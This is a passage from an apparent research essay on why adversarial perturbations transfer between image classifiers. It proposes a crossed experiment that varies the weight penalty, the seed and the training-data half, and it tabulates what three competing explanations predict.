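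Nearly all adversarial perturbations transfer if the steps are long enough. When Liu and colleagues kept extending single gradient steps computed on VGG-16, every image eventually fooled ResNet-152 as well, at an RMS distortion below 81. Changes this large provide little evidence that the two networks share a weakness to small perturbations.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment that combines these controls would vary the penalty, the seed and the budget independently. For example, a researcher could train one architecture with five penalties and six seeds per penalty. For each penalty, three networks would be trained on one half of the training images and three on the other half. This gives 30 networks and 870 ordered pairs of source and target, of which 150 have the same penalty and 720 have different penalties.

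The researcher would choose test images that all 30 networks classify correctly, then attack every network with a minimum-norm attack and at several fixed L2 budgets. At each budget, the researcher would also test random noise of the same length. For each image and pair of networks, the researcher would record whether the attack succeeded, both networks' wrong answers, the gradient alignment R, and the estimated distance d from the image to the target's boundary. The experiment should include networks with and without batch normalisation, since the penalty acts differently in each.

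The three views of the 2013 results make different predictions:

| Measurement | Weak regularisation brings the boundary close | Models learn the same features | Smoother sources attack better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm as the penalty grows | rises, at first without loss of accuracy | rises if the penalty suppresses non-robust features, at some cost in accuracy | rises |
| Alignment between networks trained on different halves | low for weak penalties, higher for strong ones | substantial even for weak penalties | rises with the source's penalty |
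| Transfer to a fixed target at equal budgets | improves if a stronger penalty removes fitted noise from the source | changes little unless the penalty changes which features the source uses | improves with the source's penalty |
| Wrong answers | agree less when the networks fit different noise | agree more often than the models' favourite errors would explain | no clear prediction |

The predictions overlap, and the shared-features view is the hardest to refute because a penalty can change which features a network uses. It helps to compare networks trained on the same half of the data with networks trained on different halves. If weakly penalised networks share fooling directions only when they were trained on the same images, fitted noise explains the sharing better than features of the task do.

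Gubri and colleagues' weight-decay sweep suggests that transfer could instead be best at a moderate source penalty. Since the targets here would have five different penalties, the experiment could show whether the best source penalty changes with the target's.

The measurements for each image allow a more direct test. If the target's boundary is roughly flat, an attack with budget ε should succeed when εR > d, as it does for linear classifiers. If this rule predicts transfer equally well for every combination of penalties, the penalty affects transfer only by changing the alignment R and the distance d. If attacks from strongly penalised sources still transfer better at the same R and d, either the rule leaves out a relevant factor, such as the curvature of the loss, or the distance estimates are less accurate for some penalties than for others.
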